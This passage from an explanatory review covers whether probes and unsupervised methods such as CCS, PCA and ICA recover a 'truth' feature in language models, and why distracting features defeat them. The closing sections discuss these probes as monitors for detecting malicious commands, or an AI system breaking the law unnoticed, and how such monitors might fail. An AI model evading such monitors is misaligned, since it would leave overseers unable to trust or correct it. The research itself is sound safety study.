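ICA achieved 25 per cent of the best rotation's improvement for Pythia and 40 per cent for ResNet-18. It did best on masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, with nearly 60 per cent. ICA fits each copy separately, whereas finding the best rotation requires matched pairs of representations. But even the best linear map leaves the two copies of Pythia 13 per cent of the maximum distance apart on the models' own training data.

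Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to plain autoencoders trained on four image data sets to check for the true factors. They measured modularity, the degree to which each coordinate tracks only one factor. ICA raised modularity from 0.34 to 0.79 on simple synthetic scenes, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on real photographs of a robotics setup. Its average over the four data sets was 0.65, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for three methods designed for disentanglement. A fourth such method, which restricts the latent variables to discrete values, scored higher than ICA on all four data sets. The researchers followed earlier work in using the true factors to choose the training settings, so these are best-case results.

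They also applied ICA to a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, and used it to detect whether a particular gene had been altered, in batches of experiments held out of training. Compared with standardizing the activations alone, ICA raised AUROC for all six genes, by between 0.004 and 0.025. A rotation adds no information, but the classifier consisted of decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time. The gain therefore suggests that the ICA coordinates separate biological differences from batch differences somewhat better, though there is no list of the true factors to check this against.

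### When language models have the same outputs

For the last layer of a language model, there is an exact theorem about agreement, due to Roeder, Metz and Kingma in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2021). Let *f*(*x*) be the activation vector after a text *x*, and let *g*(*y*) be a vector of weights for each possible next token *y*, a word or piece of a word. The model computes

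p(*y* | *x*) = e^(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ_*y*′ e^(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′)).

If we compare a token *y* with a fixed reference token *y*₀, the denominator cancels:

log p(*y* | *x*) − log p(*y*₀ | *x*) = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)).

Two models with the same output probabilities have the same left-hand side. With *M* activations, we can choose *M* tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, which gives *M* linear equations for *f*(*x*). Solving them shows that one model's activations are *A* times the other's, where the matrix *A* is the same for every text. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the independence requirement and shows that, under suitable conditions, a linear property found in one model holds in every model with the same outputs.

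If a linear probe can read truth in one model, a linear probe can therefore read it in the other. But the same is true of Alice's opinion and every other rival with a linear direction, so this agreement between the models doesn't distinguish truth from its rivals.

It also leaves open which feature is most prominent. Suppose a model has one coordinate that is 1 or −1 depending on truth, and another that is 2 or −2 depending on Alice's opinion. PCA finds Alice's opinion because it varies more. A second model could multiply the truth coordinate by 3 and divide the corresponding weights in *g*(*y*) by 3. Its outputs would be identical, but PCA would find truth. Training may favour similar scales in every run, which would prevent this. If the two models differed only by a rotation, PCA would find the same feature in both, though that feature might not be truth.

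Real models never have exactly the same outputs, and nearly equal outputs do not guarantee that their representations agree. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The researchers construct two models that arrange their clusters of inputs differently, so that the cat cluster may be next to the dog cluster in one model and next to the ship cluster in the other. The arrangement affects which label each model ranks second for a picture of a cat, but if both are almost certain that it is a cat, this difference hardly affects the KL divergence. By making the models more confident, the researchers reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the similarity between the representations stayed at 0.001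 or below, on a scale where 1 means that they are linearly equivalent.

It is less clear that training produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers from different starting points and found two that arranged their clusters differently. In one, trucks were between cars and ships, and in the other they were between cars and horses. The two had almost the same test loss, but the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, which is not close. Each network also had only two activations to represent ten classes. In a simpler synthetic task, wider networks agreed more than narrow ones, which is encouraging for large models.

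The researchers also define a stricter distance between outputs that does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. With *M* activations, the guarantee is informative only when this distance is below 1/(2*M*), or about 0.0001 for 4,096 activations. Even their image classifiers with two activations were too far apart to meet this threshold.

### Why training might produce a truth direction

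For truth, at least, training could plausibly lead to the right kind of feature, because false statements tend to appear together. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event really happened. About 2 per cent of the events had certainly not happened, and pairs of these appeared in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance.

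The toy network memorized the usual attribute of each subject, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, within the first 1,000 batches of training. A linear separation between true and false statements appeared only after about 7,500 batches. The network produces this separation by adding its representations of the memorized attribute and the attribute in the input, with opposite signs. If the two attributes match, they largely cancel and leave a short activation vector. If they don't, the vector is longer. The next step rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect.

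Llama-3-8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, behaved as this account predicts. It assigned the correct ending of a statement a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the truth direction to the activations tended to raise that probability again. But these results do not show that the larger model computes truth in the same way as the toy network. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible way for a truth direction to arise, and probably not the only one.

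In this account, a statement counts as true if it matches the claim usually made in the training data. A network would therefore memorize the museum's misprinted opening time and treat the correct one as false. Training would produce the same feature in every run, but that feature would differ from truth wherever common text is wrong. The same reasoning predicts rival features, such as one that tracks the author's political views, which tend to stay constant throughout a document.

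### How far truth directions generalize

If a probe has found truth, it should also work on kinds of text it was not trained on. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on labelled affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. On the more capable models, the choice among four types of probe made little difference. The researchers concluded that earlier failures with negation, such as those reported by Levinstein and Herrmann, came from the models and not the probes.

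"Success" here means only that the AUROC was above 0.5, the level of guessing, so a probe could succeed while making many mistakes. The choice of layer also matters. For each model, Bao and colleagues used only the layer that best separated true from false statements, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes that Poulis and colleagues found to misread negated sentences came from layers 4 to 10 of the instruction-tuned version of the same model, so both results could be right.

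Other tests suggest that the probes detect something the network learned. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on exam and trivia questions. On the exam questions, these probes generally did better than probes trained on questions from the same exam.

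In a practical test, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each trivia question from Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those that the probe classified as true. About 55 per cent of all the answers were correct, compared with 64 per cent of those kept. The probe discarded about a fifth of the answers, of which, by our calculation, only about 20 per cent were correct. The probe is a useful filter, but more than a third of the answers it kept were wrong.

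None of these tests separates truth from what people widely accept as true. Bao and colleagues say that their probes probably capture an overlap of the two, and that they did not test whether the models use the feature.

### When another feature is more prominent

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard tests of unsupervised methods are probably too easy. In these tests, truth is usually the most prominent difference between the examples, and about half of the examples are true. The researchers built data sets without these advantages and tested a range of methods on two sizes of Llama 3.1. The methods included CCS, PCA, prompts in which the model labels its own examples over several rounds, and easy-to-hard probes, which learn from labels on an easy task (here, judging which of two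 numbers is larger).

One set of tests used pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, with a distracting feature added to a randomly chosen solution. Other tests used existing data sets in which each text has two properties and the prompt asks for one of them.

| What the prompt asks | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which maths solution is more correct? | A professor agrees with one solution | Most methods lose more than 10 percentage points |
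| Which maths solution is more correct? | One solution has extra punctuation | Most stay within 5 points of their usual accuracy |
| Which maths solution is more correct? | One solution is in the past or future tense | Most stay within 2 points |
| Is this political statement factually correct? | Whether it is left-wing | All methods except ensembles of PCA probes follow political leaning more than correctness |
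| Is this online comment sexually explicit? | Whether it is toxic | All methods except the repeated self-labelling follow toxicity about as much as explicitness, or more |

When the prompt asked about political leaning instead, every method followed political leaning more than correctness. The methods seem to follow whichever feature is more prominent, largely regardless of how the question is worded. As with the pictures that Zietlow and colleagues altered, the information was still there, but something else stood out more. The professor is similar to Alice in the 2023 experiments on CCS, except that nobody had to insert politics or toxicity. The easy-to-hard probes had similar problems, so labels do not help much if they come from a task without the competing feature.

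Canavan and colleagues hoped ensembles would help, because truth might be one of many prominent features even if it is not the most prominent. They combined up to 256 probes and weighted them either by agreement with the rest of the ensemble or by accuracy on the easy task. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that followed factual correctness more than political leaning. The team also trained probes on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. These combinations sometimes did better than existing methods, but none was reliable across the tests.

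Most probes also performed poorly when their training data contained few or no failures. The researchers trained them on sequences of computer commands, 99 or 100 per cent of which were safe, then tested whether they could recognize malicious sequences. Only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC above 0.75, scoring 0.87. The same probe scored 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. In another test, which mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the judgements as to the maths.

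The researchers helped the unsupervised probes by using labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true". But the models were from 2024 and answered without reasoning first. A stronger model might represent the correctness of a maths solution more prominently than a professor's opinion, but nobody has shown this.

### Worst cases and average cases

Researchers disagree about what these results mean partly because they apply different standards. Under a worst-case standard, a method is acceptable only if it excludes every rival that could plausibly exist. Christiano and colleagues use this standard, describing their research as a game in which one player proposes a training method and another looks for a plausible way it could fail. A proposal fails if a single human simulator fits all the labels, however unlikely that simulator is to appear. Researchers who use an average-case standard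 ask how often a method finds truth in the networks people actually train, and they give little weight to an imaginary rival.

Farquhar and colleagues take a position closer to the average-case standard. In an online discussion that accompanied their paper in December 2023, they said they were more than 95 per cent confident that CCS would not be directly helpful for making AI systems safe, and 70 per cent confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They could not have left a 30 per cent chance that some such method will help if they had regarded the disentanglement theorem as proof that all of them must fail.

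An average-case argument for trusting a method usually starts from its record on questions people can check. Suppose we initially give a method a 40 per cent chance of finding truth, a 20 per cent chance of finding well-informed human opinion, and a 40 per cent chance of finding something else. We then test it on many checkable questions. A method that finds truth or well-informed opinion will pass, but one that finds something else has only a 1 per cent chance of passing. If the method passes, the chance that it has found truth rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.004), or about 66 per cent, and the chance that it has found human opinion rises to about 33 per cent. More checkable questions can't raise the chance of truth above two-thirds, because truth remains twice as likely as opinion however many the method passes.

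Success on checkable questions is therefore some evidence about uncheckable ones, but how confident it can make us depends on how plausible the remaining rivals were at the start. Researchers can learn more about that by testing the method on questions that experts can answer but ordinary labellers cannot, hiding the experts' answers from it, and seeing whether its answers match the experts' or the labellers'. If they matched the experts' in all of 20 independent experiments, the method's true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. It would take 299 experiments without a failure to bring that figure below 1 per cent.

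These numbers apply to new cases only if those cases resemble the experiments. The maths problems with and without a professor show how much a small change in the data can matter. Questions that no expert can answer differ from every question in such a test, and no number of experiments can show that the difference is harmless. We would need some understanding of why the method works, such as evidence that the network uses the feature in the same way on both kinds of question.

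How much of this uncertainty is acceptable depends on the use. The probe that filtered trivia answers was helpful even though more than a third of the answers it kept were wrong. It would be much riskier to rely on a similar probe to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Canavan and colleagues warn that people might not discover the method was inadequate then until it failed catastrophically.
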